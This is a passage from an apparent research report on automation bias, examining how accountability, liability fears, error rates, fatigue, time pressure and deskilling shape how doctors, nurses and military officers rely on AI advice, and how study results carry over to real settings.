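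Telling people that they are responsible for a decision does not seem to be enough to make them check an AI system's recommendations more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, asked participants to select job applicants using a dashboard that showed such recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that the decision was their responsibility, and the rest read only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder did not. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants. A reminder of responsibility differs from accountability because it does not lead people to expect questions about their decision. It also gives them no particular reason to doubt the system.

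Two further results show how much the effect of accountability depends on the task. In experiments without automation, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found that having to justify how they reached a judgment changed neither people's accuracy nor their strategies (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*). Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people manage resources alongside an agent. The half who expected an interview afterwards shared significantly more with the agent, according to León, Chiou and Wilkins, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which is apparently the published version. But the other half had been told that nobody was collecting data, so the difference may have come from being observed rather than from having to explain. The agent was also a partner to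 share resources with, not an adviser that could be wrong.

Automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Few studies have isolated the effect of accountability, and those above differ too much in what they measured to support a single estimate.

### An interview is not an inquest

Even if the student results are reliable, talking with an experimenter is unlike the proceedings that professionals fear. The last two columns of this table give only outlines because procedures vary by country and service.

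| | Laboratory interview | Court case or inquest | Military investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to explain | Near certain | Low for any one decision | Low, and depends on someone reporting harm |
| What triggers it | Taking part | A bad outcome | A bad outcome that comes to light |
| Delay | Minutes | Months or years | Days to years |
| Audience | A stranger with unknown views | Lawyers, experts, and a judge, coroner or jury | Often officers of the same armed force |
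| Possible consequences | Embarrassment | Damages, loss of reputation or licence | Reprimand, end of a career, rarely prosecution |

Accountability may change professionals' behavior less than that of students in a laboratory, even though professionals face far worse consequences. The student knows that an interview will take place that afternoon, while a radiologist who reads thousands of scans a year may never be sued, and any penalty would come years later.

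The audience also differs outside the laboratory. Wilkins points out that in ordinary working life people usually know whom they answer to, and often what that person wants. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with professional staff from advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Making an officer more accountable to a commander who wants more targets each day may therefore make the officer less careful.

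Courts and investigators also hear mostly about decisions that went wrong, while experimenters ask about every decision, including those that turned out well by luck. Hospitals and military headquarters could do something similar by asking people to explain a random sample of their decisions. People would be more likely to have to explain a decision and less afraid of doing so, and reviewers who did not yet know the outcome could judge the process fairly.

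### How jurors judge a doctor who used an agent

The prospect of blame can increase or decrease reliance. Someone who follows a recommendation can point to it if things go wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) note in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that public officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. But someone who expects to be asked why they let a computer decide may reject advice they cannot explain. Which choice better protects them from blame depends partly on how other people judge the decision.

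Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or non-standard care, and whose patient then came to harm. Jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care and giving standard care. The usual treatment may therefore not always be the safest choice legally, at least as lay people would judge it.

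In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had used no AI. Jurors tended to be more lenient when told how often such systems are wrong, which is reasonable because a flag that is usually false is weaker evidence of carelessness.

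The jurors in both studies read a short scenario and gave an answer, without hearing experts argue, receiving a judge's instructions or deliberating with other jurors, so their answers may not match real verdicts. Many malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury. But doctors can become defensive just because they believe the record of a flag they dismissed would look bad, even if they can't predict a verdict accurately.

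### The radiologist's incentives

Suppose the agent flags a scan. The radiologist examines the mark, decides it is almost certainly a harmless blood vessel, and puts the probability of cancer at 2%. That is below our screening programme's threshold of 4.8%, so the radiologist should not recall the patient.

The radiologist's own stakes may be different. A needless recall is unpleasant for the patient but rarely leads to a lawsuit. If the radiologist doesn't recall a patient who has cancer, however, a lawyer can show that the radiologist overruled software that had found it. Suppose this prospect makes a missed cancer a hundred times as bad for the radiologist as a needless recall. The same formula then gives a personal threshold of 1/101, or about 1%, and the radiologist recalls the patient.

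| Whose costs | Needless recall : missed cancer | Recall if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The programme | 1 : 20 | 4.8% |
| The radiologist, after a flag | 1 : 100 | 1.0% |
| The radiologist, if the agent's silence gives some cover | 1 : 10 | 9.1% |

Suppose an agent flags a mark on a screening image, and 20 of every 1,000 patients with such a mark have cancer. Recalling all 1,000 would mean 980 needless recalls, while recalling none would miss 20 cancers. If the screening programme considers each missed cancer as bad as 20 needless recalls, missing 20 is as bad as 400 needless recalls, so the programme would prefer the radiologist to overrule the agent. If the radiologist considers each missed cancer as bad as 100 needless recalls, missing 20 is as bad as 2,000, so recalling everyone is the better choice for the radiologist. Researchers who only counted how often the radiologist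 followed flags might diagnose automation bias, even though the radiologist checked the mark and knew it was probably harmless.

The last row shows how blame could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. If the agent marks nothing and the radiologist sees a shadow with a 6% chance of cancer, the programme wants the patient recalled. A radiologist who expects to be forgiven for missing a cancer that the agent also missed might not recall her. This is more speculative, because jurors in Bernstein's study showed little sign of judging such a radiologist more leniently than one who worked without AI.

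Our ratios are invented, and many radiologists care more about the patient than about a lawsuit. The direction of the first effect is still plausible, because a patient's later diagnosis reveals when a radiologist has overruled a correct flag, but nobody notices when a radiologist overrules a false one. To correct this imbalance, a hospital would have to count the rightly dismissed flags as well.

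Hospitals and agencies can add to the imbalance by asking for an explanation only when someone disagrees with the agent. The hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled "mandatory", but not to follow the label. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct an error if doing so took extra effort. A form that doctors fill in only when they overrule the agent also makes disagreeing take more effort. Asking for a short reason for both agreeing and disagreeing, or for a random sample of both, would at least not favour agreement.

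Having to explain their decisions can also make people rely too little on an agent. An officer who can tell an investigator only that the system gave a target a high score has a weak justification for the decision, however accurate the system is. This might help explain why Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes from a system than from human analysts. It might also help explain why explanations of the system's output narrowed the gap, since they give an officer something to repeat to an investigator. The experiment did not test this interpretation, and the officers may instead have found the explained advice more credible.

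None of these studies measured how doctors or officers change their use of an agent when they fear blame for its errors. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects reliance on its forecasts.

### How patients see an expert who uses an agent

Reputation is a more common form of accountability than a lawsuit. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people recruited online to imagine themselves as patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. In a video, a technician made either two mistakes or none. Depending on the version, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or had an AI system monitoring throughout. Every mistake was corrected, and every scan succeeded.

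Participants thought less of a technician who made mistakes, even though no harm resulted. Their trust in the AI hardly depended on the technician's performance, which is reasonable, since the AI had made no mistake. They also rated the technician's expertise higher with automatic monitoring (5.7 on average) than when the technician asked the AI for help (5.0) or used the book (4.6). The difference between asking the AI and using the book could have been due to chance. In an earlier study of academic advisers, the type of help made no clear difference to perceived expertise.

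On this evidence, a technician who worries about looking incompetent would therefore have no reason to avoid an AI check. But the AI in the videos was always right and the technician always did what it said, so the experiment doesn't show what patients think of an expert who overrules an agent or makes a mistake by following one. It also measured trust and willingness to return rather than blame, and a patient may trust a technician less without believing that anyone deserves punishment.

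### What a commander answers for

Commanders answer for their own orders and, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for crimes their forces commit. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. This doctrine is harder to apply when officers rely on software, because an agent cannot commit a crime and an officer who honestly believes a mistaken recommendation usually has not committed one either. If no subordinate has committed a crime, the commander may be answerable only for their own conduct, such as putting a system into use without finding out how often it errs or leaving officers too little time to check it.

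The law generally judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. This is in principle process accountability, since it excludes hindsight. It protects an officer who checked carefully and was unlucky, but it could also protect one who hardly checked, if the armed force had approved the system and everyone else relied on it in the same way. The standard can encourage checking only if investigators ask what information the officer could have obtained, as well as what was on the screen. A current map that takes a minute to open counts as available under that test, even if the software never displays it.

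People can also feel less responsible for a decision when many of them share it. Israeli procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. If the target is wrong, the officer can blame the analyst, the analyst can blame the software, and the developers can blame the two people who were supposed to check it. Cummings argues that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", distancing people from the harm they do and making it easier not to feel responsible. She suggests having as few people as possible share a decision so that each feels accountable for it. That conflicts with the case for a second, independent check. Skitka and Mosier's experiments give no clear reason to prefer fewer people, because working in pairs made no significant difference to the students' errors.

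### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on its human operator instead of being shared. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the organisations that built and bought it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although design, training and automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

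The same problem has arisen with weapons. During the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Cummings, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Although the operators technically had the final say, they had very little control with so little time and an unreliable display. Blaming them would not give future operators more time to decide.

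Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. An officer who had a current map and an hour to spare, but checked neither the map nor the photographs, bears serious responsibility. Fault depends on whether the person could have found the error and had the authority to act on it. Without both, more accountability cannot improve the decision, though it may give the operator a reason not to report near misses.

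Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI as the military uses it more widely (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). If approval is only a formality, it identifies someone to blame but does not protect bystanders.

### What the rules require of human judgement

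The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much time or information that judgment requires, and it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because the directive covers weapons, it seems largely to exclude planning software that proposes a list of targets and leaves people to choose the weapon and order the strike, even though that software may have more influence than the weapon on who is killed.

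Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about the person in charge. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output, disregarding or overriding it, and stopping the system. The article also names automation bias as something these people should remain aware of. Kupfer's participants checked more when warned about errors but not when reminded of their responsibility, and naming automation bias is closer to the warning. But awareness is a modest safeguard, since training in using AI did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from flawed advice.

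The article's requirements do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act placed AI in medical devices in the second group. Once the requirements apply, a hospital in the EU will have to ensure that someone can overrule its diagnostic software. The Act will not impose that duty on an EU member's army for software that selects people to attack, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

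## What do short, fast sessions leave out?

A law can require that someone be able to overrule an agent, and that person may work with it every day for years. Participants in a typical experiment see about 30 cases in a single session, which is too short for them to get used to an agent that is nearly always right, fall out of practice at working without one, or become exhausted. Short sessions therefore probably exaggerate both how many mistakes an agent causes and how watchful its users would be after months of use. Researchers still disagree about whether experts lose skill this way. A time limit can make people less accurate without making them much more likely to follow wrong advice.

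### When the agent is seldom wrong

Researchers who study wrong advice need enough examples of it to analyze. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion on 12 of 40 scans, and Holbrook's robot gave its opinions at random. If an agent were wrong in only 1% of cases, a participant who saw 30 cases would have a 74% chance of seeing no errors (0.99³⁰). Researchers would need more than 300 such participants to observe 100 wrong recommendations.

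Researchers who run short sessions therefore have a good reason to make the agent err more often, but the error rate can change how closely people check. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals an error. A person who checks all the advice will find an error about every three minutes if 30% of it is wrong, but only about every 100 minutes if 1% is wrong. Someone with other work to do may reasonably check less at the lower rate, unless the errors are very harmful.

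People may also get worse at noticing errors when errors are rare. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that people who search images tend to stop sooner when targets are rare. An agent's mistakes are rare targets for the person who has to catch them. The paper also cites a luggage-screening experiment in which people detected threats more accurately when the software's false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing like a threat. These obvious mistakes may have kept the screeners alert.

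People can learn caution from an agent's errors only if they find out about them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult an AI chatbot set to answer wrongly about half the time. In one experiment, people who never learned whether their answers were correct rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who learned the result after each question, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, rejected 42% of the wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. But if feedback helped, people using a fielded agent that is rarely wrong, and whose mistakes may surface years later, have few chances to learn the same caution.

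The next table compares 1,000 cases in a laboratory with 1,000 in the field. The rates are invented.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that is wrong | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 10 |
| Share of wrong recommendations followed | 60% | 90% |
| Errors that get through | 180 | 9 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 1 |

Laboratory results overstate the number of errors twentyfold, but they also overstate the effectiveness of the human check fourfold. A hospital deciding whether to use the agent should care most about the nine errors that get through. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the agent's mistakes should also know that they catch only one in ten.

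That low rate does more harm if the agent gets worse. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images confuse the software, and the share of wrong advice rises from 1% to 10%. Until the doctors realise this and start checking more, 90 errors will get through in every 1,000 cases instead of nine.

### When most alerts are false

An agent can be right in most cases even when most of its alerts are wrong, as in our screening programme. Anyone who uses such a system for long will see many false alarms, and clinicians override most of the routine alerts they get from hospital software.

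Smith and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated drone in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts if the system often gave false ones. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. In another experiment, an aid made mistakes on targets that were easy to see. People judged it by those visible mistakes, so they trusted and relied on it less, even when it performed perfectly on the difficult targets, where they needed it most.

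A high override rate doesn't prove under-reliance, though. About 88% of the alerts from the sepsis model described earlier were false, so out of 1,000 alerts, 120 would be for patients who had sepsis. Suppose clinicians override 900 of them. If they are good at telling true alerts from false ones, they override all 880 false alerts and only 20 true ones. If they override alerts without looking, they override 108 true ones on average. The override rate is 90% in both cases, but overriding without looking leaves 88 more patients with sepsis without a response.

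Clinicians can also learn to click past an agent's alerts while relying too much on the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. A half-hour session with a handful of alerts gives people little chance to develop either habit.

### Do experts lose their skill?

When doctors use an agent for months, they get less practice at working alone. The fall in unaided detection during colonoscopy, mentioned earlier, comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

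The researchers did not assign colonoscopies to the two periods at random. As Sánchez points out, the season, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend might explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

Another reaction, collected by the Science Media Centre (2025) in Britain, was that people might disagree about how much a loss of skill matters. Some might not mind it if doctors found more cancers overall, while others would worry about software repeating its own mistakes on a massive scale without proper supervision. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, and now find them in 35% with the agent but only 22% without it. If the agent is unavailable one day in 20, they still find adenomas in about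 34% of patients overall, so patients are better off on average. But doctors who have become worse at finding adenomas alone may also be worse at finding the ones the agent misses.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

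| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After they stopped using it, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they had started, once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Their unadjusted average stayed above its starting level because three of the seven doctors, who had found the fewest polyps at the start, each performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase and so pulled the average down less than before.

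The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding those.

Another difference is that Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors in the Norwegian trial after taking the AI away, whereas doctors in the Polish study were still using it for some patients. Pedersen's team suggests that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software was marking polyps for them, a habit that might persist on days without it. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to a hospital whose software fails for a morning, and the Norwegian trial to one that stops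 using AI altogether.

Beginners may learn from an agent. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer. In the second, one group saw an AI system's assessments of the first 15 of 30 chest scans, while another group worked alone throughout. On the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed alone, the group that had started with the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate and caught more of the cancers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, reports better colonoscopies from those who had trained with AI.

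In the first experiment, novices who had the AI only while they were learning raised fewer false alarms when they later worked alone, but they also missed slightly more cancers. Their accuracy still rose from 68% to 71%, though this change could be for the worse if missed cancers are weighted as heavily as in our screening programme. The study by He and colleagues also covered only a limited number of cases over a limited time, so it can't show whether these doctors would go on to develop the skill of today's specialists.

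### Working through the night

Volunteers in short experiments rarely work when exhausted, but soldiers and hospital doctors often do. Smith and colleagues kept 36 US military personnel awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the sea floor for potentially dangerous objects. All had trained for this task as part of their job. In some sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets. It missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, much as systems in service do. The participants accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in every object they reported.

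Each participant did one session without the software while rested, and three with it. The table shows the sessions with the software.

| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Average time taken, in minutes | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong reports (0.5 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

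The participants did not accept more wrong advice when tired, and they found as many targets as before. Nobody worked without the software when tired, so it is unclear whether it protected them from fatigue or they would have done just as well alone. When rested, they found 79% of the targets with or without it. The most tiring sessions also came last, so practice may have made up for some of the fatigue.

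Participants' confidence became less informative after a night without sleep. They were as confident as before in their correct reports, but more confident in their false ones. An experiment that recorded only accuracy and reliance would have missed this. It matters in practice because the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. An officer who receives a tired operator's reports is less likely to tell a real threat from a false one.

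Even this long experiment was less monotonous than the real job. Every set of images contained five of the main targets, while naval operators may search a whole set and find nothing. Participants who know there is always something to find have a reason to keep looking.

### Does a time limit increase over-reliance?

Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would follow a faulty AI rather than override it. Gupta presents this as a warning about decisions in war, but the figure comes from an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which 485 people answered trick questions. A chatbot was available on all but one question, and about half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each.

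| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80% | 67% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 75% | 72% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but it did not make them follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. If anything, they followed its right answers less often, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

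The tripled odds come from an analysis that pooled all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments. It compares people who accepted a wrong answer with those who both rejected it and found the right one. The odds tripled mainly because successful corrections became rare. With the time limit, the share of people who accepted a wrong answer rose by only about four percentage points, while the share who corrected it fell by about 12 points, to 6%, because more people rejected the chatbot's answer but failed to find the right one. The estimate is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from almost no change to a tenfold increase.

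A doctor's own wrong diagnosis may be as dangerous to a patient as one copied from an agent, but the two errors need different remedies. A warning about automation bias won't help someone who already doubts the agent and has no time to work out a better answer.

Time pressure can also make following an agent more sensible, because when people's own answers get worse, a less accurate agent can still be worth using. With the 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot regularly got 71% of questions right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People answering alone got 33% right. By the formula we used for Qazi's physicians, regular users would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was wrong less than about 65% of the time. Without a time limit, that threshold is about 56%. These are rough estimates, because the regular users had chosen to rely on the chatbot and may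 have differed from the others.

### A time limit is not a heavy workload

Kahn's cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. A soldier in combat may face a deadline like that, but an officer at a headquarters or a radiologist with a full list usually has too many cases for the time available and can decide how long to spend on each.

The American targeting expert who said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour had an average of 45 seconds for each one. He might have spent that long on every target, or he might have spent 20 seconds on each of 70 clear cases and had more than three and a half minutes for each of the other ten. If he chose those ten well, he could have checked them against another source. An experiment with a fixed time limit for each case rules out this strategy, so it may exaggerate the harm of a heavy workload.

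An experiment with the same time limit for every case may also understate the harm, because in practice the agent often influences which cases get extra time. An officer who hurries through the targets that the system scores highly will spend only 20 seconds on each of its most confident mistakes. A brief task doesn't reproduce the interruptions of a working day, or the knowledge that every minute spent on one patient keeps another waiting. In a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, those pressures may continue for days.

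People who can set their own pace don't necessarily do worse when they speed up. Smith's participants took almost 30% less time in their last session than when they were rested, and still found about as many targets. Practice and wanting to go to bed may each have contributed to that speed, but neither affects people the way a countdown on the screen does.

### Options that never reach the screen

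In the cases discussed so far, the person had something to accept or reject, but many agents also decide what the person gets to consider. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that this is a separate problem from automation bias. A commander with automation bias can still see the other possible targets, but in what Talbert calls the triage trap, the system shows only one and the commander never learns that there were others.

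Suppose a fighter is in an apartment block at noon, where a strike would probably kill six bystanders. That night he will drive home alone along an empty road. Software that ranks opportunities by how soon a strike is possible may show the officer only the apartment block. The officer might correctly identify the fighter, weigh the likely deaths and make a defensible decision to strike or hold off. A researcher who scored that decision against the software's recommendation could record appropriate reliance, even though the officer was never shown the option that would have killed no bystanders.

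Clinicians face a similar problem when software chooses which patients they hear about. A radiologist can still find a tumour that the agent failed to mark, because the whole scan is on the screen, but a nurse who phones the patients on a list can't notice that someone is missing from it. The program that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care left out many Black patients in this way, so doctors and nurses had no advice about them to reject.

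Most laboratory tasks can't detect such omissions, because participants choose from fixed options written by the researchers. For example, someone judging a hotel review can always answer "genuine" or "fake", so the agent may persuade them to choose the wrong answer but can't remove the right one from the options.

People have always filtered options for one another. Staff officers decide what to show a commander, and they overlook things too. Some filtering is also unavoidable, since reviewing 1,000 possible targets for 20 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. Software might also present options that a tired staff would have missed. Talbert accepts that the problem is older than AI, but thinks that AI makes it worse by speeding up decisions. A commander can also ask a staff officer what else they considered, but may have no way to find out what software discarded if it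 keeps no record. And if a whole army uses the same software, every headquarters may overlook the same option.

Talbert offers examples rather than measurements. In one training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which used an AI system to watch a hotel's cameras. A man from the other team left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system did not recognise him and gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and identified him by his slightly uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because another sensor had suggested the man had left, and because the footage still existed.

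## How can a study be designed so that its results carry over?

Researchers need to know the right answers to count an agent's mistakes and the mistakes people make by following it. An exercise like Talbert's can provide them, because afterwards the two sides can compare notes and establish that the man really had left the hotel. For the results to hold elsewhere, researchers also have to vary, or at least measure, whatever is likely to differ in the field, such as how often the agent is wrong. Hospitals can then test a laboratory result in stages, up to a randomised trial with patients. Armed forces can carry out the early stages, but after a real strike they may never learn who was in the building.

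### Mechanism, direction and size

The mechanism behind an effect carries over more easily than its direction, and the direction more easily than its size.

An artificial experiment can be enough to establish a mechanism. Holbrook's robot was unrealistic because it only guessed. But since its advice contained no information, the researchers knew that people who deferred to it were responding to something other than its accuracy. A realistic robot that was usually right would have made this harder to see. Defenders of artificial experiments therefore argue that readers should ask whether such a study tests an idea about how people behave, and should not expect its numbers to forecast anything. This is a good defence, but it does not justify using the 58% of disagreements in which Holbrook's students gave way as an estimate for officers.

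Even if doctors respond to advice in the same way everywhere, an agent can raise their accuracy in one setting and lower it in another, because the share of wrong advice differs. Suppose, as in our earlier example, that right advice raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 9. In a laboratory where 40% of the advice is wrong, the agent lowers average accuracy by 0.6 points. In a hospital where 5% is wrong, it raises average accuracy by 4.3 points. A researcher who concluded from the laboratory result that the agent makes doctors worse would be wrong about the hospital.

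The size of an effect is the hardest result to carry over because every effect modifier can change it. The two colonoscopy trials found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. A regulator who wants to know whether a hazard exists may need only the mechanism, but a hospital deciding whether an agent is worth its price needs to know the size of the effect.

### Sampling cases as well as people

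Researchers usually report how many people took part because they want their results to apply to other people. A hospital also wants them to apply to other patients and to mistakes the agent has not made yet.

Each radiologist in Dratsch's study saw 12 wrong suggestions. Suppose some wrong suggestions are much more tempting than others, and the share of people who follow them varies between suggestions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 12 suggestions, the choice of suggestions alone gives the average share a standard error of 5.8 points (20 ÷ √12). Testing a thousand more radiologists on the same 12 would not reduce this error, but using 48 suggestions would halve it.

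Even one test item can greatly affect a study's results. The Australian cadets might have appeared far more careful if they had seen a more familiar object instead of the oddly shaped camera.

Researchers can draw cases at random from real records, add extra examples of the rare kinds, and note how common each kind is in practice. They can then weight the results back to the real proportions. This corrects the average, but it doesn't remove any change in behaviour caused by seeing so many rare cases in one sitting.

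### Reweighting a result for a different clinic

Researchers can adjust for differences between people in the same way, provided the study included each kind of person. A clinic can estimate how its own staff would handle wrong suggestions by weighting the result for each of Dratsch's groups by that group's share of the clinic's readings:

expected accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share in the clinic × group's accuracy in the study)

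| | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Share in an equal mix | Share in a senior clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | One third | 10% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | One third | 20% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | One third | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 30.0% | 38.8% |

Only five of the study's 27 radiologists were very experienced, and the average for the whole group was 26.6%. A clinic with mostly very experienced radiologists would underestimate them if it applied this average to its own staff.

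The adjustment is valid only if radiologists in the clinic respond to wrong suggestions as radiologists with the same experience did in the study. If only the clinic's radiologists can see a patient's previous scans, and this helps them reject bad advice, then access to those scans is a second effect modifier that differs, and the researchers would need to have measured its effect too. The study must also have included every kind of reader the clinic employs. For example, researchers can't use Dratsch's results to estimate the effect on a trained radiographer who reads mammograms, or Kahn's results from cadets to estimate the effect on a colonel.

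Reweighting can also make an estimate less certain. Just over four fifths of the 38.8% comes from the five very experienced radiologists. If their true accuracy when given wrong advice were 35%, the clinic's figure would drop to 31.4%.

Weighting cannot correct for something that never varied in the study. All of Dratsch's radiologists worked with a system that was wrong on 30% of the main cases. If it were wrong on only 5%, radiologists with the senior clinic's mix of staff would be right 81.8% of the time when the suggestion was right and 38.8% when it was wrong, or about 80% overall. But this assumes that they would catch the same share of errors when errors were rare, which the study did not test. If they caught only half that share, overall accuracy would fall by just one point, so a clinic that monitored only accuracy might never notice.

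To find out whether a system's error rate affects the results, researchers could randomly assign some radiologists to a system that is wrong 5% of the time and others to one that is wrong 30% of the time. They could vary accountability in the same way. Reweighting the existing results can't show the effect of accountability, because nobody in the study expected to answer for a missed cancer.

### Nurses with good, mediocre and misleading predictions

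Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, varied the quality of an agent's advice. Their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, tested 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants imagined that they were monitoring patients remotely, reviewed ten historical cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

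Every case showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the experimental condition, an AI system added a percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, both or neither. The predictions were very good for some patients and badly wrong for others, and the researchers compared performance across this range instead of averaging over it.

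*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by the three researchers, gives the main results. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well participants, working without AI, distinguished emergency patients from the others. Suppose that without AI they rated their worry at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 100% would close it, and after a fall of 120% they would be slightly more worried about the patients who were fine than about the emergency patients.

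Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would not have revealed this. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction on one of those cases, they tended to get it wrong too. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

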